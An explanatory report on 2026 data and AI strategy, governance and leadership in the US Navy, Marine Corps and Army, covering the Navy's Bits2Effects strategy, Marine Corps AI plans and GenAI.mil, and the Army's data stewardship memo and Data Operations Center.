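The department announced its Strategy to Weaponize Data and Artificial Intelligence on 14 July 2026. MeriTalk dates the release to 15 June, but DefenseScoop also puts it in mid-July. The data and AI chief's office led the work for more than a year with AI specialists from the Navy and Marine Corps, according to the U.S. Navy's *Acting Secretary of the Navy Signs Strategy to Weaponize Data* (2026). Hung Cao signed it as acting secretary. Harper (2026) reports in *Trump announces nomination of Hung Cao as SECNAV* that Cao took over after John Phelan's ouster in April and that President Trump nominated him for the permanent job on 1 September. The CIO was also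 temporary in July, so acting officials held all three posts most responsible for the strategy when it came out.

The seven-page strategy centres on the "Bits2Effects Cycle", a five-step process for turning raw data (bits) into results in combat (effects). Barrett (2026) sets out the steps in Military Times. Suppose that a Navy jet flying from a carrier meets an unfamiliar kind of radar jamming:

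1. Collect: the jet automatically saves its sensor recordings of the jamming. According to Wagner, combat aircraft have so little storage that they often record over one flight's data on the next.
2. Transport: the carrier sends the recordings to people who can analyse them. Warships at sea have such limited connections that it can be faster to fly a hard drive home.
3. Classify and give access: software marks the recordings with the right security level, so that cleared engineers can open them without waiting for someone to consult the rules.
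4. Develop and analyse: the engineers use AI to find the pattern in the jamming and write a change to the jet's software.
5. Test and use: the engineers test the update and send it to the squadron. The next flights record how well it works, which starts the cycle again.

The department's main measure of success is "mean time to effect", the average time from capturing data to getting a result. This measures only speed, so a quick software update that does little against jamming would still improve the figure. The Navy's chief technology officer, Justin Fanelli, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Navy CTO* that the strategy gave "permission from the secretary to sprint". He wants to judge AI projects by how much time or money they save compared with the previous method, which is a better test than counting pilot projects, then expand the ones that work and drop others.

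Fanelli's approach works best for tasks with a clear baseline. According to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*, a Navy AI programme cut one submarine planning task from 160 hours to ten minutes. Other benefits, such as better-informed decisions in battle, are harder to measure.

### What the department has to do, and by when

Cao's strategy has six goals: faster use of AI in operations, better data, better computing infrastructure, simpler governance, a more skilled workforce, and closer partnerships with companies, universities and allies. Unlike the Department of the Air Force's April 2026 strategy, it attaches deadlines and at least one number to these goals.

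| What the department must do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up an AI War Council to rank uses of AI, direct resources to them and approve wartime rule changes in advance | First quarter of fiscal 2027 (October to December 2026) |
| Begin putting generative AI on ships | First quarter of fiscal 2027 |
| Write a plan for training staff and creating jobs in data and AI | First quarter of fiscal 2027 |
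| Double the number of qualified data engineers, data scientists and AI engineers | Fourth quarter of fiscal 2029 (July to September 2029) |
| Keep an official inventory of AI uses, ranked by feasibility, impact and fit with missions | None reported |
| Keep a department-wide data and AI "roadmap", a task for the data and AI chief | None reported |

The first three deadlines fall at the end of December 2026. It is unconfirmed whether the department has met any of them.

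The requirement for ships also covers Marine expeditionary units, the forces the Marine Corps keeps deployed at sea. The department wants them to run language models and AI agents on their own equipment, so that the tools still work when an enemy jams or cuts communications. Sailors and Marines would build their own applications on top of these tools. Without a connection, crews may have to judge a model's mistakes without help from specialists ashore.

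The AI War Council would decide in peacetime which rules on data sharing, classification and AI use could change once a war began, so commanders would not have to wait for permission during a fight. But the council would have to approve the changes before anyone knew what the war would look like or how well the AI systems of the time would work.

The strategy also repeats the line from Hegseth's January memo that says moving too slowly is a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment". The Decoder takes "alignment" to mean how well AI systems do what people intend. However, the line comes from a passage about handling risk assessments and organisational hurdles as if the country were already at war, so it could also refer to agreement between offices. Both readings favour speed, but accepting misaligned AI on a warship is a much bigger risk than skipping a round of staff coordination. The department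 also wants decisions about risk made at the lowest level, which makes the judgement of junior officials and commanders more important.

Cao made Barry Tanner the permanent CIO on 18 August and put him in charge of carrying out the strategy, according to the U.S. Navy's *Acting Secretary of the Navy Appoints M. Barry Tanner* (2026). Tanner, a retired Navy captain and the former deputy CIO, oversees more than $12 billion in information technology. The data and AI chief's office, which has a much smaller portfolio, wrote the strategy.

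### The Marine Corps's service data officer

The Marine Corps calls its data and AI chief the service data officer. The officer's powers come from Marine Corps Order 5231.4, *Marine Corps Data and Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, dated 11 March 2024. The order gives overall leadership on data and AI to the deputy commandant for information, a general at Marine headquarters, and puts the service data officer under that general.

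On paper, the service data officer has more authority than most officials of this kind. The officer advises the commandant, who heads the Marine Corps, on data and AI. The officer also sets policy on both and is the service's "final approval authority" for them. Every year the officer must publish a data plan and an AI plan, which are as binding as the order itself. The officer appoints the associate data officers who carry out policy in other parts of the service, and oversees the Marine Corps Software Factory. The officer must also deliver a data catalogue and a library of approved AI models, and is accountable if the service breaks its data standards or ethical AI principles.

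The limits on the service data officer's authority mostly concern money and control of data. One deputy commandant draws up the budget and another decides what equipment Marines need, while the service data officer only contributes to both. Senior leaders also act as "data stewards" for their own fields, such as aviation, logistics and personnel, and set the rules on who can use the data in those fields. For example, the service data officer can approve an AI tool for maintaining aircraft, but needs the aviation staff to supply the data and the budget staff to find the money.

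The officer chairs two working groups intended to bring these people together, the Functional Data Working Group and the Artificial Intelligence Working Group, which also covers the ethical principles. Data stewards must attend both, and commanders in the Fleet Marine Force, the service's operating forces, must each appoint a data and analytics officer to take part. Each group tries to align policy and spending across the service and sends recommendations to higher boards for decision, so the chair cannot settle disputes over resources within the groups.

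### Colin Crosby's case for experiment

Colin Crosby was service data officer by mid-2025. Crosby's start date and predecessor are unconfirmed. The latest dated confirmation is from March 2026, when Crosby opened a four-day workshop at Quantico, Virginia, according to the programme for the U.S. Marine Corps' *Generative & Agentic AI Workshop* (2026).

Crosby was also deputy chief data officer for the whole Department of the Navy, a double role that follows from Sasala's plan for two deputies. The Navy's own deputy, Nathan Hagan, worked in the office of the chief of naval operations, according to Federal News Network's *Navy putting AI into practice through low-risk, high-reward uses*. The 2024 order requires the Marine officer to help the department's chief write data policy. One person in both roles can keep Marine rules consistent with the department's, but reports to both a Marine general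 and the department's data and AI chief. The Marine general was probably the steadier boss, because the department had so many acting chiefs.

Crosby described a "risk-tolerant, experimentation-driven culture" in GovCIO Media & Research's *Marine Corps Embraces AI for Battlefield Edge in New Implementation Plan*, in which Marines build and test AI tools under realistic conditions and trust comes from both successes and "instructive failures". But Crosby limited this tolerance for risk to testing and listed many safeguards, including written risk assessments, bias checks, ethics board reviews, human control and built-in fail-safes.

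Crosby said the service could combine speed with these safeguards "without cutting corners". This is difficult because every review takes time and specialist staff, and Marines lacked the Pentagon's responsible-AI tools on classified networks. The Navy department's 2026 strategy adds pressure to move quickly. Marines have to follow its wartime approach to risk as well as their own 2024 order, which calls for AI that is "responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable, and governable".

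### The plan for an AI-enabled force by 2030

Lieutenant General M. G. Carter, then deputy commandant for information, approved the first Marine Corps AI implementation plan on 23 April 2025. Crosby co-wrote it. The plan covers fiscal years 2025 to 2030 and builds on an AI strategy the service published in July 2024, according to Semper Admin's *SI Overview and Authorities*, a plain-language guide to Marine Corps rules.

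The plan's first practical step was to send digital transformation teams to three commands: II Marine Expeditionary Force, Logistics Command and Marine Corps Forces Pacific. The teams digitise paper processes, connect data sources and build AI tools for local needs. They also report to the AI working group at least every quarter, so that headquarters learns what units lack. The first team was due in place in March and the second in June, apparently both in 2025. Crosby described the teams as already at work in mid-2025, but their results are unconfirmed.

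The table compares the plan's five goals with what the Marine Corps has done since. The milestones run from 2024 to 2027, and their years are based on their order in the schedule.

| Goal | Planned milestone | Related steps so far |
|---|---|---|
| AI governance | September 2025 | January 2026 order on generative AI; July 2026 manual on AI, data and software |
| A workforce competent in AI | March 2026 | Compulsory basic course, announced in May 2026; fellowships at the Naval Postgraduate School |
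| AI matched to missions | June 2026 | Unconfirmed |
| Partnership and collaboration | September 2026 | A hackathon planned with the Naval Postgraduate School for October 2026 |
| AI deployed at scale | September 2027 | GenAI.mil open to all Marines |

The Marine Corps has mostly delivered rules, training and access to software built by others. The July 2026 manual, announced in the U.S. Marine Corps' *Announcement of Enterprise Artificial Intelligence, Data, and Software Information Resource Manual*, continues this pattern. It names six standard platforms, including GenAI.mil and the Maven Smart System, and units should check these before buying a separate tool, according to Semper Admin's *Enterprise AI, Data, and Software Platforms*. This should reduce duplication, but it also leaves less room for the local experimentation that Crosby wanted.

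The fellowships and the hackathon give Marines more freedom to build things themselves. The fellowships put enlisted Marines, officers and civilians into mixed teams that work on real military problems, according to Semper Admin's *MARADMIN 135/26*. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Calling Message for Convening of a United States Marine Corps* (2026) called for participants in a five-day hackathon, but it is unconfirmed whether the event took place.

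### GenAI.mil and the 45-minute course

On 21 January 2026, Carter made the Pentagon's GenAI.mil the Marine Corps's standard generative AI platform. The order, *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance*, opened it to all Marines, civilian staff and contractors on government equipment. Users may not enter personal or health information and are responsible for checking the output.

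The order requires the service to move all duplicate general-purpose use to GenAI.mil, but Marines can keep using other approved systems, such as the Army's CamoGPT. It controls new tools more tightly, now requiring commands to get approval from the deputy commandant for information before they start developing or buying their own generative AI.

Four months later, the U.S. Marine Corps' *Mandatory Completion of the Basic Artificial Intelligence Course* (2026) required every active-duty and reserve Marine to complete an online course of about 45 minutes by 31 December 2026. The order came from the training command, not the service data officer. The command hopes that Marines will finish with an "intrinsic motivation" to keep experimenting with AI while taking account of risk.

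The course is meant to raise awareness rather than teach technical skills, and the Marine Corps records only whether a Marine has completed it. The service planned intermediate and advanced courses for fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026. The number of Marines who have finished the basic course is unconfirmed.

### The new office name

The Service Data Office is now called the Chief Data and Super Intelligence Office. Semper Admin attributes the new name to a Marine Corps message, MARADMIN 521/26, which implements the federal change of terminology and keeps the office in charge of AI strategy, policy and oversight. The exact date of the change is unconfirmed, but the hackathon announcement still used the old name on 7 August 2026. It is also unconfirmed whether Crosby leads the renamed office.

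## Who has led data and AI for the Army, and what did they push for?

The Army has had much less turnover than the Navy. David Markowitz became its chief data officer in October 2020 and apparently stayed for at least five and a half years. At least three people have held the post:

- Dates unconfirmed, before October 2019: Thomas Sasala, who then took the same job at the Department of the Navy.
- Unconfirmed date to October 2020: Greg Garcia. Garcia had become deputy CIO in October 2018, according to the U.S. Army's *Gregory L. Garcia* (2018), and was doing both jobs by the time Markowitz replaced him, FedScoop reported.
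- October 2020 onward: Markowitz, whose full title is chief data and analytics officer. Markowitz has a doctorate in operations research from MIT and had spent eight years in senior jobs on the Army staff, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Installs New Chief Data Officer* (2020). He was also acting CIO from 10 February 2023, Federal News Network reported, until Leonel Garciga took over that summer.

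The U.S. Army's website lists Markowitz as both deputy CIO and chief data and analytics officer. The page is undated, but it names Gabriele Chiulli as acting CIO, so someone must have updated it after Garciga left on 1 May 2026. But other parts of the page are years out of date. It is unconfirmed whether Markowitz still held the post in December 2026.

### No confirmed AI chief

Markowitz's title does not include AI, and it is unconfirmed whether anyone has formally been the Army's chief AI officer. The Army's website lists nobody with that title among the CIO's senior staff. Hegseth told every service chief to appoint an AI Integration Lead by February 2026, but the Army's choice is unconfirmed.

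Several officials share the work, and the CIO writes the rules. In the U.S. Army's *Chief Information Officer Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models* (2024), CIO Garciga's office warned that AI tools can invent facts and give biased answers, and required a "robust review process" for their output. Garciga also signed the U.S. Army's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance with Records Management* (2025), which covers privacy and freedom of information as well as records.

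Garciga still wanted soldiers to experiment. In DefenseScoop's *Leonel Garciga exits role as Army CIO*, he compared the right conditions for this to a "safe playground", with soft ground, a fence and cameras. He preferred commercial products to ones built specially for the Army, and said the service already used AI in cyber defence, healthcare and readiness management.

Chiulli, who had defended the Army's block on the Air Force's chatbot in 2025, inherited rules that were already becoming outdated. In AFCEA's *The Army Positions Its Networks, IT and Schoolhouse for a Complicated Future*, he said that many Army policies "don't make sense" for AI agents. He wanted to replace them with something closer to a user manual, so that soldiers who search for how to use AI get a useful answer. Demand for tokens, the units in which AI providers measure use, was also exceeding the Army's supply, and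 other leaders joked about having to ask him for more. He said his office was "starting to get" the Army's AI governance together, two years after Garciga's first guidance.

In 2020, the Army separated the CIO's job from that of the G-6, the general who heads communications on the Army staff. The CIO advises the civilian secretary, while the G-6, Lieutenant General Jeth Rey, works on how information moves across networks in the field. Rey still held the post in June 2026, according to *Lt. Gen. Jeth Rey Highlights Army's Data Management, Tech Adoption Priorities* (Smith, 2026).

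Other AI projects come from outside both offices. David Fitzgerald, the deputy under secretary of the Army, announced Project ARIA, in which three teams work with technology companies on practical AI tools. The project followed an exercise that Army Secretary Daniel Driscoll held with AI experts in September 2025, according to the U.S. Army's *Harnessing AI for the future*. The Army also has an Artificial Intelligence Integration Center, whose staff have tested drones and software with soldiers on exercise in Germany. With so many offices involved, it is hard to identify one official responsible for all of the Army's AI.

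### A data plan without a matching AI strategy

The Army's main public plan in this field, the *Army Data Plan* (2022), aims to change the service's culture through small, clearly defined projects in which better use of data brings operational success. These projects need a common foundation: a catalogue of data services, standard ways for software to exchange data, and easy access to cloud computing. Units appointed "data champions" to encourage the change, according to the U.S. Army's *Army intelligence leader*.

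Markowitz told Breaking Defense that the Army should concentrate on the "prioritized, authoritative data" its organisations need rather than try to capture all its data. He said it should also keep a clear record of where that data came from and control who can see it. At a planning meeting described in the U.S. Army's *Data a challenge for command and control*, he asked how well the Army understood the data it uses to control its forces.

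No public Army AI strategy comparable to the 2026 strategies of the Air Force and Navy departments has been confirmed, so outsiders can't check the Army against a list of deadlines as they can the Navy. The Army's clearest AI deadline came from Hegseth, who in 2025 ordered the service to have AI-driven command and control at its theatre, corps and division headquarters by 2027, according to Federal News Network's *Army launches AI and machine-learning career path for officers* (2025).

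### Who answers for which data

Markowitz's authority comes largely from the U.S. Army's *Army Data Stewardship Roles and Responsibilities (Fiscal Year 2025)* (2025), a memo that Garciga signed on 28 April 2025. It replaced an April 2024 version that, Markowitz told Breaking Defense (2024), partly formalised jobs people were already doing. He wanted to settle who does what "so that we get speed".

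The memo divides responsibility among four "mission areas": warfighting, intelligence, business systems such as payroll, and the networks and security that support the other three. According to Breaking Defense, a three-star general oversees each area except business systems, which a senior civilian oversees. A chain of data officials serves below these leaders.

| Role | Who makes the appointment | What the person answers for |
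|---|---|---|
| Mission area data officer | Markowitz, from the mission area leader's nomination | All data in one mission area, which the officer divides into domains |
| Data steward | Mission area data officer | One domain, including its rules on quality, security and access |
| Functional data manager | Data steward | The data for one function within a domain, and a record of who uses it |
| System owner or data custodian | Functional data manager, for custodians of data products | Running the system, labelling and cataloguing its data, and giving approved users access |

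Large commands can also have their own chief data and analytics officers, who promote the use of data in the command's decisions. The role was optional under the Army's 2024 memo. Army Cyber Command appointed Jeff Jones to it in May 2024, according to the U.S. Army's *ARCYBER Data Management and Analytics Directorate* (2025). Since 2025, the chief data and analytics officers in major commands and the four mission area data officers have had to send Markowitz's office quarterly performance reports.

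Garciga did not include a procedure for disputes. Suppose a division wants data from an intelligence system and the data steward refuses. The steward answers to the mission area data officer for intelligence, so the division would presumably complain to that officer first and then to Markowitz, who approves the officer's appointment and reviews it every year. But the division has no stated right of appeal, and there is no deadline for a reply. The seven-day limit in Hegseth's January 2026 memo covers only requests from the Pentagon's central AI office.

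### The Army Data Operations Center

A year after the memo, officers in the field were still struggling to get data. More than 60 people from the Army and the wider military attended a planning session at Fort Gordon, Georgia, in early 2026 and asked for help, according to DefenseScoop's *Inside the Army's new data operations center* (2026). Brigadier General Michael Kaloostian described lieutenant colonels "banging their heads against the wall" as they tried to connect systems, with no help desk to call.

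Some of the trouble was technical. During an exercise in Colorado, data from the Army's intelligence platform reached the 4th Infantry Division so slowly that it disrupted the choice of targets, and the division's small data team spent its time looking for the fault instead of training. But in Breaking Defense's *Army Data Operations Center is open for requests* (2026), Kaloostian blamed most of the frustration on "red tape", such as the separate access requests a unit may need to make when its data sits in different clouds or regions.

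The Army opened its Data Operations Center on 3 April 2026 as a 180-day pilot with Kaloostian in charge. He called it a "9-1-1" for units with data problems. The center belongs to Army Cyber Command, according to the U.S. Army's *Army launches data operations center to give warfighters the decisive edge* (2026). The staff who fix data problems therefore work outside the office that writes the data rules. Chiulli has said the CIO's role is to help the center with governance and connecting systems.

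Only divisions and larger organisations can ask the Army's data operations center for help. A division's data staff submit a ticket online or telephone the center (DefenseScoop, *Army's new data operations center may stay 'lean' on people*, 2026). A team on call day and night works out what is wrong and how urgent it is, putting real operations ahead of exercises. Senior engineers take over harder cases. A third team records the solution for use when another unit has the same problem.

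The center received seven requests in its first five days and 68 in its first two months, including at least one in support of the war with Iran. One of the first came from the Army's surgeon general, so demand extended beyond combat units. The total since May and the share of requests the center has solved are unconfirmed.

Chad Nash, the center's deputy, says that problems that once took two months to solve now take days (Harper, 2026, *Army extends ADOC pilot by a year*). This is the best available evidence of the center's results, but Nash wants the center to continue. In May he had already put the usual time at days or sometimes weeks, so the two-month cases may have been unusual. Some of the improvement probably comes from automation, since the staff used AI agents to build forms and workflows for a process that nobody had documented before.

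In May, Kaloostian said of the center, "It's free right now." Its 25 staff were on loan from other organisations, including the Artificial Intelligence Integration Center, and its Maryland office was also borrowed. The organisations that lent them bore the cost and gave up some of their best people. By November the center's leaders had a rough, unconfirmed estimate of what a permanent version would cost.

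The Army was due to decide the center's future by 1 October 2026. Instead, it extended the pilot to 1 October 2027, and Colonel Reginald Evans now directs the center. Evans recommends making the center permanent, but needs time to create posts that can replace the borrowed staff. Kaloostian was less sure the Army would need it forever. He thought AI might eventually do the whole job, though not within two or three years.

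At the launch, Rey said the Army had a data management problem. Evans now says it also has a "data access problem", and promises to remove any security boundary between soldiers and the data they need. It is unconfirmed whether the center can overrule a data steward who refuses a request. If not, the center can speed up requests but still needs the steward's agreement.

### Units that cannot use the data

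Better connections do not help a unit that lacks the people or equipment to use the data it receives. Myers (2026) reported in *The Army wants its units to use more data* on 19 November, the same day Evans spoke about the extension, that many Army units are not built to use more data. Army and industry speakers suggested that AI could help by moving intelligence more quickly between levels of command. Evans expected gaps to appear as the Army pushed data from its theatre headquarters down to individual soldiers.

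The center's design leaves much of this problem unsolved. A battalion or brigade cannot call it directly, and a division can only ask for help if someone there recognises a data problem. Major General Mark Miles, who helps run the Army's cyber school at Fort Gordon, told AFCEA that the service still has to work out where in a corps, division or brigade to put people with the right skills. He also expects units to need their own storage and computing, because they will have to make decisions when an enemy has cut their communications.

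The Army announced a new AI career field for officers, called 49B, in *Army establishes new AI, machine learning career path for officers* (2025). Officers who already have other specialties can volunteer to transfer, and those with advanced technical degrees have the best chance. Those selected receive graduate-level training and learn to build, deploy and maintain AI systems for uses such as supply, robotics and battlefield decisions. The Army may later open the field to warrant officers, its technical specialists.

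Selection began in January 2026, and the Army planned to move the first group into the field by the end of September. The number of officers chosen is unconfirmed, as is whether the Army met that date. Even if it did, these officers have probably done little yet to fill the gaps, because graduate training takes time. Many of the younger soldiers who now handle data problems taught themselves, according to Kaloostian.

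The Army has also sought outside expertise, swearing in four executives from companies including Palantir and Meta in June 2025 as reserve officers in a new unit, Detachment 201. They serve as part-time advisers who can influence senior leaders, but there are too few of them to staff a division.

### The Army's own chatbot

The Army had its own chatbot, CamoGPT, when the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil in December 2025. CamoGPT was still available on 21 January 2026, when a Marine Corps order listed it as an approved system. It is unconfirmed whether the Army has since closed it, as the Air Force closed NIPRGPT, or kept it for work that GenAI.mil does not cover. Garciga's preference for commercial products would favour closing it.

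Soldiers have found generative AI useful in modest ways. The officials who write Army doctrine, the service's guidance on how to fight, use it to check grammar and suggest ideas. One told DefenseScoop that a tool had turned the team's initial thoughts into three paragraphs, from which they kept one "really powerful and useful sentence". The Army's training plan for these writers calls for placing an experienced user of language models among them. Security limits how soldiers can use these tools. The military's senior authority on bomb disposal technology has warned technicians not to upload closely guarded technical material even to the Pentagon's own platforms.
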